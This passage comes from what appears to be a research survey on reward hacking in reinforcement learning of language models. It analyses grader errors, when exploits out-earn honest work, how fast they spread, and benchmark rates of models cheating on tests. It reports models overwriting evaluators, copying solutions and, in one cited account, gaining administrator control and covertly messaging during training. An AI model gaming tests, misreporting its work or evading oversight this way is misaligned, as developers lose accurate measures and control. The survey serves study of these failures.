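A developer can't detect the problem from the grader's own records. Moya and colleagues compare two cases with the same model, prompts, grader and training method. In one case every accepted answer is correct, and in the other some are wrong. Nothing in the training procedure depends on which case is true, so the outputs, verdicts and updates have the same probabilities in both. Any test computed only from these records would therefore flag a problem equally often in either case. The developer needs other information about correctness, such as a person's knowledge of the subject.

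### Random and systematic errors side by side

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random grading errors with errors attached to recognizable outputs. They used addition and subtraction of long decimals because a program can grade the answers perfectly, and then added faults to that program. In the main experiments, they trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps, with four attempts at each problem. The table shows the percentage of new problems each model solved on a single attempt after training, as scored by the program without the added faults.

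| Fault added to the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random did far less harm than accepting any wrong answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of their answers and still did mostly sound arithmetic, but once nearly every attempt earned full reward, training gave them little incentive to improve. When the word was "python", they began writing code, which they could not run, and made up its output.

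The researchers then rewarded a different three-word phrase in each training run to see why accuracy levels off in some runs and collapses in others. For each phrase, they measured how often the untrained model used it and whether attempts containing it were more or less accurate than average. "Reason step by" appeared in about 13 percent of outputs, and those outputs were less accurate than average. When the grader rewarded it, the model repeated its instructions instead of answering, and accuracy fell to 2 percent. "To the result" was about as common, but outputs containing it were more accurate than average, and accuracy leveled off at 68 percent. "Let me verify" was rarer and appeared in less accurate outputs, so rewarding correct work made it rarer still, and accuracy reached 89 percent.

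A grader's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. The grader that accepted approximate answers was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range it accepted, keeping only answers on one side of the true value. The narrower grader made fewer mistakes at the start but produced worse models, especially with OLMo, apparently because it pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

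The exploit also had to earn reward fairly reliably. When the grader wrongly rewarded "python" only 80 percent of the time, accuracy no longer collapsed completely, though the models learned much more slowly. At 50 percent, they stopped exploiting the word and learned almost as well as with a perfect grader, which fits the idea that an exploit must earn more reward than honest work. A different model, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so that fault didn't affect it.

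These results address Simplicia's objection by showing that the kind of mistake can matter much more than the number of mistakes. They also support the claim that training selects exploiting behavior, but not the stronger claim about a general motivation, because a habit of saying "Certainly" is only a local exploit. The researchers also planted the faults themselves, in a single type of arithmetic problem, although the main pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

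Graders can fail in similar ways even when nobody has deliberately broken them. Plesner and colleagues replaced their programming tests with AI judges that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the model's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final score was 0.869, close to the 0.884 reached with actual tests. They did only one run with each judge and did not identify what the model had exploited.

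Gupta and Joshi's review does identify the exploit in other experiments. In one, phrases that sound like the start of reasoning easily swayed the judge, and 94 percent of the trained model's outputs were "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that took hold within about 170 steps. Egashira and colleagues cite a comparison by Huang and colleagues in which AI judges were more accurate than rule-based checkers on a fixed set of answers but were easier to exploit and led to worse models after training.

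### When the grader rejects correct work

False negatives seem safer because they don't reward bad work. On their own they usually slow training, and policies often find ways around them. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues made the grader reject every arithmetic answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept using English but inserted repeated words that fooled the language-detection software. Both models still learned the arithmetic, but more slowly. However, if a grader rejects every answer in some subject, the model gets no signal to learn from in that subject.

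Ordinary false negatives can also lower a model's final performance. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 rejected mathematics answers, 38.5 percent of which were correct. The checker had often rejected these because it did not recognize their format or notation. Repairing such mistakes during training raised average performance from 51.8 to 54.5.

Rejecting correct work is more dangerous when an exploit is also available. Suppose a task-tracking policy solves 80 percent of its tasks, while an exploit gets past the grader 70 percent of the time. If the grader accepts all correct work, the task-tracking policy scores 0.8 and the exploit 0.7. If the grader rejects a quarter of correct solutions, the task-tracking policy's score falls to 0.6, and the exploit now earns more, provided the same fault doesn't block it too.

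Egashira and colleagues found that the two kinds of error can interact unpredictably. OLMo learned the task slowly when the grader rejected English answers, and plateaued when it rewarded "Certainly". When the grader had both faults and the rejection of English took priority, OLMo's performance collapsed completely. With the same grader, Qwen only learned more slowly, because it switched to Chinese and stopped saying "Certainly".

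Experiments by Wu and Tang, which Gupta and Joshi summarize, come closer to the danger in the arithmetic example. Wu and Tang gave models a programming task in which they could overwrite the code that evaluated them. The models at first tried to cheat, failed and backed off, but they later cheated successfully, most readily when honest work earned little reward. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up cheating in 99.9 percent of its attempts and solving only 1.2 percent of the problems.

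## How large the reward gap must be, and how fast it wins

A short calculation shows why Wu and Tang's models cheated most readily when honest work earned little reward, and how often an exploit must succeed before training favors it.

### The break-even point

An honest attempt earns f + (t − f)p on average, where p is the chance that the attempt is correct, and t and f are the chances that the grader accepts correct and incorrect work. Suppose the model can instead use an exploit that the grader accepts at rate e. The reward gap D is then

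D = e − [f + (t − f)p]

The exploit beats an honest attempt when D is positive, which happens when p is below (e − f)/(t − f).

Suppose a grader accepts 95 percent of correct work and 2 percent of ordinary incorrect work, and an exploit gets through 60 percent of the time. Honest work and the exploit earn the same average reward when the model solves the task about 62 percent of the time (0.58/0.93). If the model solves it 90 percent of the time, honest work averages 0.857 and the exploit earns 0.257 less. At 30 percent, honest work averages 0.299 and the exploit earns 0.301 more.

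The grader is equally accurate in both cases, so the difficulty of the task matters as much as the quality of the grading. For honest attempts to earn more reward than the exploit on the harder task, developers would have to halve the exploit's success rate. Fixing the grader's ordinary mistakes would barely help. The break-even point would fall only to 0.59 if the grader accepted all correct work, and it would rise slightly, to 0.63, if the grader stopped passing ordinary wrong answers, because honest attempts had been earning reward from those passes.

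The value of p also changes during training. A model that practices honest work gets better at it, so an exploit that earned more reward at first may lose its advantage. But if the exploit spreads first, the model practices the task less and p may never reach the break-even point. The outcome can therefore depend on whether p rises faster than the exploit spreads.

### Exploiting only the hard tasks

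A policy can get more reward by choosing between honest work and exploiting based on the task than by always doing one or the other. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with p = 0.9, and half are hard, with p = 0.3. The table gives the average reward under the same grader.

| Policy | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0.857 | 0.299 | 0.578 |
| Always exploits | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
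| Honest on easy tasks, exploits on hard ones | 0.857 | 0.600 | 0.729 |
| Honest first, exploits after a failure | 0.915 | 0.705 | 0.810 |

The policy that exploits only hard tasks earns 0.151 more reward than the honest one, and it looks entirely honest to anyone who checks only its work on easy tasks. The gap between the two pure policies is just 0.022, so a developer who compared only those two might think the pressure to exploit was slight.

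The policy in the last row tries the exploit only after its honest attempt has failed, so it needs to know when that happens. A coding agent can often find out by running the tests it can see. The policy earns pt + (1 − p)e, which exceeds the honest reward whenever e is larger than f, meaning that the exploit passes more often than an ordinary wrong answer. There is then no break-even point, as long as trying the exploit doesn't itself reduce the reward.

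Neither of the mixed policies needs a model of the grader, because local exploits like those in the date-counting task would be enough.

### From a rare trick to a common one

An exploit usually starts out rare, and how quickly it spreads depends on the update rule. The simplest rule to analyze is the replicator equation, which comes from the study of evolution. A strategy's share of a population grows in proportion to its current share and to how far its payoff exceeds the average. If q is the share of attempts that use the exploit and r is the learning rate, then

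dq/dt = r · D · q(1 − q)

The odds q/(1 − q) grow by a constant factor per unit of time, so an exploit that starts with a small share q0 takes about ln(1/q0)/(rD) to reach half of all attempts. An exploit that starts a thousand times rarer takes only 6.9/(rD) longer.

Plain policy gradient, the basic method of training a model on rewards for its own attempts, is much slower. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares the two rules and finds that policy gradient scales each option's update by that option's current probability. With two options, growth is then proportional to q²(1 − q)², and the wait is about 1/(rDq0). An exploit starting out a thousand times rarer takes about a thousand times as long.

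The methods that companies use to train language models differ in how large an update they give to rare successes. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several of them increase a function of the probability that the grader marks an attempt correct. Plain policy gradient increases the probability itself. Rejection sampling, which trains only on accepted attempts, increases something close to its logarithm. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek's advantage formula, increases roughly the arcsine of its square root. The last two functions are steep near zero, so rare successes get larger updates than under plain policy gradient.

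The next table shows how long, in units of 1/r, an exploit takes to reach half of all attempts when the grader always accepts it and never accepts honest work (D = 1). The GRPO column follows from an equation that Rad and colleagues derive for error-free grading, with the exploit in place of a correct answer. The learning rate means something slightly different in each method, so the growth down each column is more informative than the differences across a row.

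| Starting share | Replicator equation | GRPO | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 13 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 63 | 1,013 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |

GRPO's extra speed depends on honest attempts failing. Suppose one attempt in a group of 16 uses an exploit and passes, while the other 15 are honest and fail. The exploit's advantage is +3.87. If 12 of the honest attempts also pass, its advantage is only +0.48, about an eighth as much. A hard task therefore helps an exploit in two ways, by widening the reward gap and by enlarging the update from each success.

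Training can't reinforce an exploit that the model never tries, and Davis and Recht note that no refinement of policy gradient changes this. A language model rarely gives an output a probability of exactly zero, but a finite training run may never sample an unlikely one. Over the 5.3 million attempts of DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, an exploit with a one-in-a-million chance on each attempt would turn up about five times, while one with a one-in-a-billion chance would have about a 0.5 percent chance of turning up. A model that can reason its way to the exploit would be much more likely to try it.

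Slow updates can also delay a switch when the best-rewarded behavior changes. In an example from Hennes and colleagues, a policy-gradient player plays a coin-matching game against a scripted opponent that plays heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails from then on. The player has almost stopped playing tails by the time tails begins to win, so it is slow to switch. For the same reason, a model that has settled on honest work would be slow to take up an exploit that appears late in training, and one that has settled on an exploit would be slow to give it up after developers repair the grader.

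Reinforcement learning selected between whole policies in an experiment with a small language model. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to imitate two characters about equally often. Alice answers multiple-choice questions correctly if they are labeled A and refuses if they are labeled B. Bob does the opposite. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions labeled A, rewarding only correct answers, and it learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on questions labeled A and fell from 40 percent to zero on the same questions labeled B. Because each character started at about half, the experiment doesn't test how a rare exploit becomes common.

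Barzdukas and colleagues also analyze an idealized case in which the policies are fixed and training changes only their shares. Every policy that earns less than the maximum reward dies out. Among policies tied for the maximum, one that starts out more common keeps gaining share relative to the others. So if a patchwork of local exploits and a grader-tracking policy tie for the maximum, a head start could decide between them, and we couldn't tell from the reward gap which one has it.

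### What holds an exploit back

Training that penalizes drift from the starting model, as DeepSeek's does, usually measures the drift by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in image generators, uses a standard result about where such training ends up if it runs to completion. Applied to the choice between an exploit and honest work, the result is

final odds = starting odds × exp(D/λ)

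where λ is the strength of the penalty. For the exploit to end up in the majority, D has to exceed about λ ln(1/q0). With a starting share of one in 1,000 and the gap of 0.301 from the hard task, any λ above about 0.044 keeps the exploit in the minority.

The penalty holds back a correct method as much as an exploit if both start out equally rare and offer the same gain in reward. Developers who raise λ to suppress exploits therefore also give up some real improvement.

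Looking for loopholes also takes effort, which leaves an agent less time and fewer tokens for the task. Suppose the search lowers its chance of solving the hard task from 0.30 to 0.25. Its expected reward then drops from 0.299 to 0.253 when it finds no loophole, and rises to 0.6 when it finds one. Searching therefore raises expected reward overall only if more than about 13 percent of such tasks contain a loophole. On the easy tasks it never does, because the exploit yields less reward than honest work even when it is available.

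### When more optimization makes the work worse

The break-even calculation assumes that the grader either passes or fails each piece of work. A reward model instead gives scores on a continuous scale. When a model is trained against one, the quality of its work often improves at first and then declines, while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimization. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

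Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of the curve. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people, and its score served as the "gold" measure of quality. They used its judgments to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimized a language model against those proxies. They did this by reinforcement learning and also by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

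best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Under best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The best-of-n formula, fitted on values of n up to 1,000, then predicted results for n up to 60,000.

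Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality held up for longer. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect, since models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the curve, much as stopping early would have, but didn't improve the curve itself. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

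The experiment leaves out human error because the gold model is correct by definition. The researchers also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. The declining curves are therefore evidence that optimization selects for behavior that exploits the grader, even when the model has no general aim of pleasing it.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers are better throughout its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random noise does not explain the decline, because here too it only slows progress. If the proxy score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of proxy score still brings half a point of quality on average.

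### Why extreme errors matter

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a KL penalty can limit the harm from a faulty reward depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn arbitrarily high scores while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model, yet are no more useful than that model.

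A numerical example shows how this is possible. Suppose the chance that the starting model produces an output scoring above x is 1/x³. If a modified model produces outputs scoring above 1,000 one percent of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average score is more than 10 points higher, and its KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.15. If it instead produces outputs scoring above a million once in every 100,000 attempts, the average is still more than 10 points higher, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. The gain therefore persists as the penalty becomes negligible, even though nearly all of the outputs are no better than before.

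The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training still has to find them. In this example, the starting model scores above 1,000 only once in a billion attempts. With light-tailed errors, a small divergence allows only a small gain in score. If the errors are also independent of quality, weakening the penalty raises quality without limit.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. Scores on text from a chat model looked approximately normal, which is light-tailed, but scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for strings that one of the reward models would overrate. A policy that produced the best of these strings one percent of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

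Quality declined in Gao and colleagues' experiments even though reward models may be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happened because errors are not independent of quality. For instance, a grader might judge very good and very bad answers exactly but make large random errors about average ones. Even if its errors were light-tailed and averaged zero at every level of quality, the highest scores would go mostly to overrated average answers, so selecting for the score would stop improving the work.

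Other mathematical work also shows that tails matter, but it complicates the rule. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the distribution of large discrepancies between a measure and its goal determines whether further optimization is useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. When both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, raising the measure still raises the goal. In one of their heavy-tailed examples, where large discrepancies tend to accompany poor results, the goal falls toward its minimum, and it falls faster when the tail is lighter. A developer who knew only the tail's weight could therefore rank two graders wrongly.

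A pass-or-fail grader has no extreme scores, because no exploit can earn more than 1. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which studies how to select among sampled answers, adapts the idea of heavy and light tails to rewards with a maximum. The tail is heavy if many of the starting model's answers already score near the maximum, and light if very few do. A heavier tail roughly corresponds to a larger q0 in the earlier calculation.

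### What later experiments changed

Researchers have since found the same rise and decline in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, though a quadratic curve in d fits about as well. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) finds the same pattern when an AI judge scores answers against a written checklist, or rubric, and researchers test the model outside its training domain.

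Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested the role of reward tails directly. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model and used a stronger one to judge the results. In some runs they raised each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. This made the grader's highest scores much larger without changing how it ranked any two answers, so it introduced no new mistakes about which answer was better. With these rewards and a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed. With a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which more strongly discourages making a rare output much more likely, the scores usually rose and leveled off. The heavy tails were artificial, and Zhang and colleagues note that common reward models look roughly light-tailed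 on ordinary prompts.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how much extra preference data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Beyond a divergence of about log M, the data can't support further gains, and more optimization risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The safe amount of optimization therefore grows very slowly with data. Taken at face value, the formula implies that increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about a quarter.

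To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The square root of log M explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation in peak quality. For the smallest reward models, log M itself fitted about as well. The researchers selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy, and no people took part, so the rule still needs testing under the conditions companies face.

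*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that performance depends on how faithful the reward is among high-quality answers, so the amount of data is not all that matters. More accurate grading can still leave an exploit in place. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), stronger AI judges made fewer mistakes about whether an answer met each item on a rubric. But a trained model still beat its starting version under the rubric and lost to it when the same class of judges compared overall quality. The rubric rewarded complete coverage more directly than it penalized wordiness, irrelevance and factual drift.

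### One grader, four outcomes

The error rate at which exploitation wins depends on the training conditions. The table uses the earlier example of a grader with t = 0.95 and f = 0.02 and an exploit that passes 60 percent of the time, and varies only the training conditions. The last column gives the exploit's eventual share of attempts, calculated with the formula for training with a KL penalty.

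| Chance that honest work is correct | Exploit's starting share | Penalty λ | Reward gap | Exploit's final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | −0.257 | Almost zero |
| 0.3 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | +0.301 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | +0.301 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.02 | +0.301 | 0.3% |

A real run may stop well before it reaches these end points. In the third case, plain policy gradient would need about 3,300/r even to bring the exploit to half of all attempts, and the penalty would slow it further. In the last case, the exploit would probably never appear in a run of five million attempts.

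Developers set the penalty and the length of training, and they can estimate p, t and f by having experts check a sample of ordinary attempts. They have no such estimate of e or q0 for an exploit that nobody has found yet, and a small sample is unlikely to contain an exploit that occurs once in a thousand attempts.

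## How often current graders are exploited

Developers usually learn about an exploit only after a model has used it. Several have reported finding exploits this way in their own training runs, and since 2025 outside researchers have measured how often finished models take a shortcut when one is available. These findings bear on two premises of the argument, that graders make mistakes a policy can exploit and that models find those mistakes.

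Companies publish few of the tasks they train on, so estimates of how many are exploitable come mainly from public tasks. Rajan, for example, found 11 hackable cases out of 49 among public bug-fixing tasks. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) listed eight flaws that recur in past incidents and built a tool that searches benchmarks for them. Thaman (2026) notes in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* that public tests commonly keep grading scripts and other revealing files where the agent can read them, and that few use the simple protections available. Developers build many training tasks from the same kinds of software project as public benchmarks, so those tasks probably share some of these flaws, but audits of benchmarks can't show how many.

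### Exploits that spread during training

The most direct evidence that training spreads exploits comes from Qwen3-Coder-Next, a 2026 coding model from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team trained it with reinforcement learning on bugs from real software projects, whose public history often includes the eventual fix. They deleted the later history from the agent's copy of each project. In a run with only that protection, the agent learned other ways to retrieve the fix as it became more capable.

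The agent needed the internet to install software and read documentation, so the team couldn't cut off access. Instead, the team blocked any command that combined a link to a code repository with a tool for fetching it, and told the agent which action was prohibited. After reading attempts from training with this block, the team concluded that the hacking had effectively stopped. The agent's average attempt meanwhile grew from 50 to 130 turns, which the team took as a sign that it was learning to work through longer problems.

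*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, presents the learning curves with and without the block as evidence that training reinforces successful cheating. Testing a finished model can't show this, because it doesn't vary whether the exploit earned reward in training. But the comparison is only one case, and a filter that recognizes certain commands could miss an exploit that uses others.

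*Kevin* (2025) describes a similar problem in training models to write fast code for graphics processors. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program it was supposed to replace. The paper's explanation matches the earlier calculation for groups of attempts, in which an exploit gains most when the honest attempts fail. The developers switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model, but it sometimes rewrote only the easy parts of a program and left the slow parts unchanged. They then changed the grader to give such answers no reward.

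Some disclosures involve commercial models. According to Rogero, OpenAI trained a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores began to mention goblins, and OpenAI then used their answers to train other models, which picked up the habit too. This looks like a purely local exploit.

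OpenAI has also published reasoning in which models in training openly planned to make tests pass without doing the work. In 2026, its models exploited an internal software system for more than two months, at first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It closed the openings and continued training, but within days the models found a new way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterward they attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find answers to the tests they had been assigned. Rogero argues that training reinforced this behavior. That is likely if the exploits raised scores, but the account doesn't include how much reward they earned.

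According to the commentary *anthropic has some alignment problems*, Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning because it was concerned about what the training data was teaching models. Developers can report only the cases they notice, so disclosures like these show that hacking occurs in commercial training but not how often.

Researchers have measured hacking rates on training tasks they deliberately made hackable. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two small Qwen3 models trained on such tasks ended up hacking in 75 and 79 percent of cases. When the researchers modified the advantages used in the training updates, the rates fell to 16 and 18 percent. The larger model scored 24.5 on LeetCode programming problems with this change and 14.0 without it, so hacking had also reduced the model's practice at solving problems legitimately.

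### When only a hack can pass

For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made hacks easy to identify by creating tasks that agents can't pass honestly. They took coding tasks from two existing benchmarks and had an AI model alter the tests to contradict the written description. In one version, a single expected answer is wrong, like the tenth test in the date-counting example. In the other, two tests demand different results for the same input. The researchers told agents to follow the description and to stop and report any test that conflicted with it, so an agent that passes has violated its instructions.

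OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong answer and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. SWE-bench is a collection of real bugs in large projects. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong answer, GPT-5 passed only 2.9 percent. The agents had more tools for the SWE-bench tasks, so the type of problem may not explain the whole difference.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them preserved most of their performance on those tasks, though agents could still write code that treated the tested cases specially. Allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33 to 38 percent.

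Giving agents a way to end the task and ask for human help cut the cheating rate of GPT-5 from 54 to 9 percent and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49 to 12 percent. It had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The OpenAI models, at least, seem to have cheated partly because they had no other way to finish.

In the break-even formula, the chance of honest success on an impossible task is zero, so a high cheating rate on *ImpossibleBench* is a poor estimate of how often a model would cheat on work it can do.

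### When honest work can succeed

Thaman's benchmark covers that case. Agents carry out multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. One program checks the result, and another searches the record of the agent's actions for six kinds of exploit, including using files that reveal the answer and faking intermediate results. An attempt can count as both correct and exploitative.

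Exploit rates for 13 models, none newer than Claude Opus 4.5, ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. The rate for DeepSeek-V3 was 0.6 percent. It has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, but its later training relied mainly on imitating examples instead of reinforcement learning. The difference in rates fits the claim that reinforcement learning selects exploits, but Thaman notes that the two models differ in all of their later training, so something else could contribute.

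Thaman also made the tasks harder, for example by enlarging the input and tightening the time limit, without adding shortcuts. A typical honest solution then took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The hacking rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3 and from zero to 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Claude increase on its own could be chance, but all 13 models hacked more often. Rates also jumped when agents reached the first step whose result they couldn't check themselves.

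Protecting the grader with stricter checks and restricted access to files cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. Developers could therefore prevent most of the hacking in this benchmark without making the tasks harder to solve.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 larger projects, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. Agents could see tests of each feature on its own, but not a second set of tests that used the features together. The benchmark measures hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, yet Anthropic's Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The worst gap was 21 points on projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000.

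Some of this was unmistakable cheating, such as one agent's 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized answers to the visible tests. But a programmer acting in good faith can also write features that work separately and fail together, and the gap counts those bugs as hacking. The gap is therefore a better measure of how far visible tests overstate quality than of how often agents exploit them.

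### Telling models not to cheat

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that models hack only because they misunderstand what people want. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found models exploiting scoring bugs even though they disavowed such strategies when asked. If misunderstanding were the only cause, clear instructions should stop the hacking. METR also tried several additions to the prompt, with the following results, which Rogero reproduces.

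| Addition to the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

All five rates are multiples of 5 percent, which is consistent with 20 attempts per rate. In samples that small, differences of 10 or 15 points could easily be chance. None of these instructions came close to stopping the hacking, but the table does not establish that any of them made it worse.

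Other experiments found much larger effects. On short *ImpossibleBench* problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under a loose prompt and 1 percent under the strictest one, which told it to stop if the tests were wrong. On the harder SWE-bench tasks, a stricter prompt lowered its cheating rate only from 66 to 54 percent.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Without an instruction against cheating, 37.1 percent of passes involved cheating. A prompt that listed prohibited behavior and threatened automatic failure reduced the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under that prompt, and instructions increased cheating in four models. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions toward probing the test's own systems.

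Instructions can therefore suppress a lot of hacking, especially if they name the prohibited behavior or tell the model what to do when it is stuck. Their success doesn't show why the model complies, because a task-tracking policy would follow such an instruction, and so would a grader-tracking policy that treated it as evidence of what the grader penalizes.

### Whether more capable models hack more

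Studies disagree about whether more capable models hack more, as Rogero points out. On *ImpossibleBench*, more capable models generally hacked more, except among Claude models. In a June 2026 study by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, they also generally hacked more, except among GPT models. On *SpecBench*, more capable models had smaller gaps. METR's 2026 results include high rates of hacking by strong models. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model on METR's standard software tasks, so much that METR did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's abilities.

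The break-even formula explains some of the disagreement. A more capable model is more likely to succeed honestly, which makes an exploit less attractive, but it is also better at finding exploits and making them work. The first effect may dominate on tasks of fixed difficulty. It disappears on impossible tasks, where no model can succeed honestly, so the ability to find exploits matters more. *Kevin* treats a stronger model as a partial remedy, while *ImpossibleBench* finds more cheating among stronger models, and both can be right.

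The studies also count different things.

| Test | Can an honest attempt pass? | What counts as hacking | Link with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ImpossibleBench* | No | Any pass | More hacking, except among Claude models |
| Cursor's study | Yes | Retrieving a known solution | More hacking, except among GPT models |
| *SpecBench* | Yes | Gap between visible and hidden tests | Less hacking |
| Thaman's benchmark | Yes | Exploits in the record, even if the result is correct | Varies by model family |

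Weaker models write more bugs, so *SpecBench* would probably find larger gaps in them even if none were cheating. Cursor's definition instead covers looking up known fixes. An AI auditor reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a harder version of SWE-bench and judged that 63 percent of the successful ones had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. Programmers routinely look up published fixes at work, but doing so defeats a test of whether the model can produce one.

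Estimates also depend on how well hacks are detected. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1 percent of passes, far more than two earlier audits he cites. One found it in 0.3 percent of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and the other in 3.4 percent of successful attempts. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that AI judges were very good at recognizing unambiguous hacks in programming tasks, and that hidden tests added little. But the monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86 to 89 percent of cheating on short problems and only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench tasks. Studies that rely on AI reviewers may therefore miss more hacks in long tasks, where strong models are most useful.

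Training can also affect how often a model hacks more than capability does. In Thaman's results, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 solved almost the same share of tasks, 87.9 and 88.5 percent, but o3 hacked in 11.8 percent of attempts and Opus in none. A gap that large could come from developers' choices about graders and later training, or from differences in what the models do when they suspect a test.

### What the low rates of late 2026 mean

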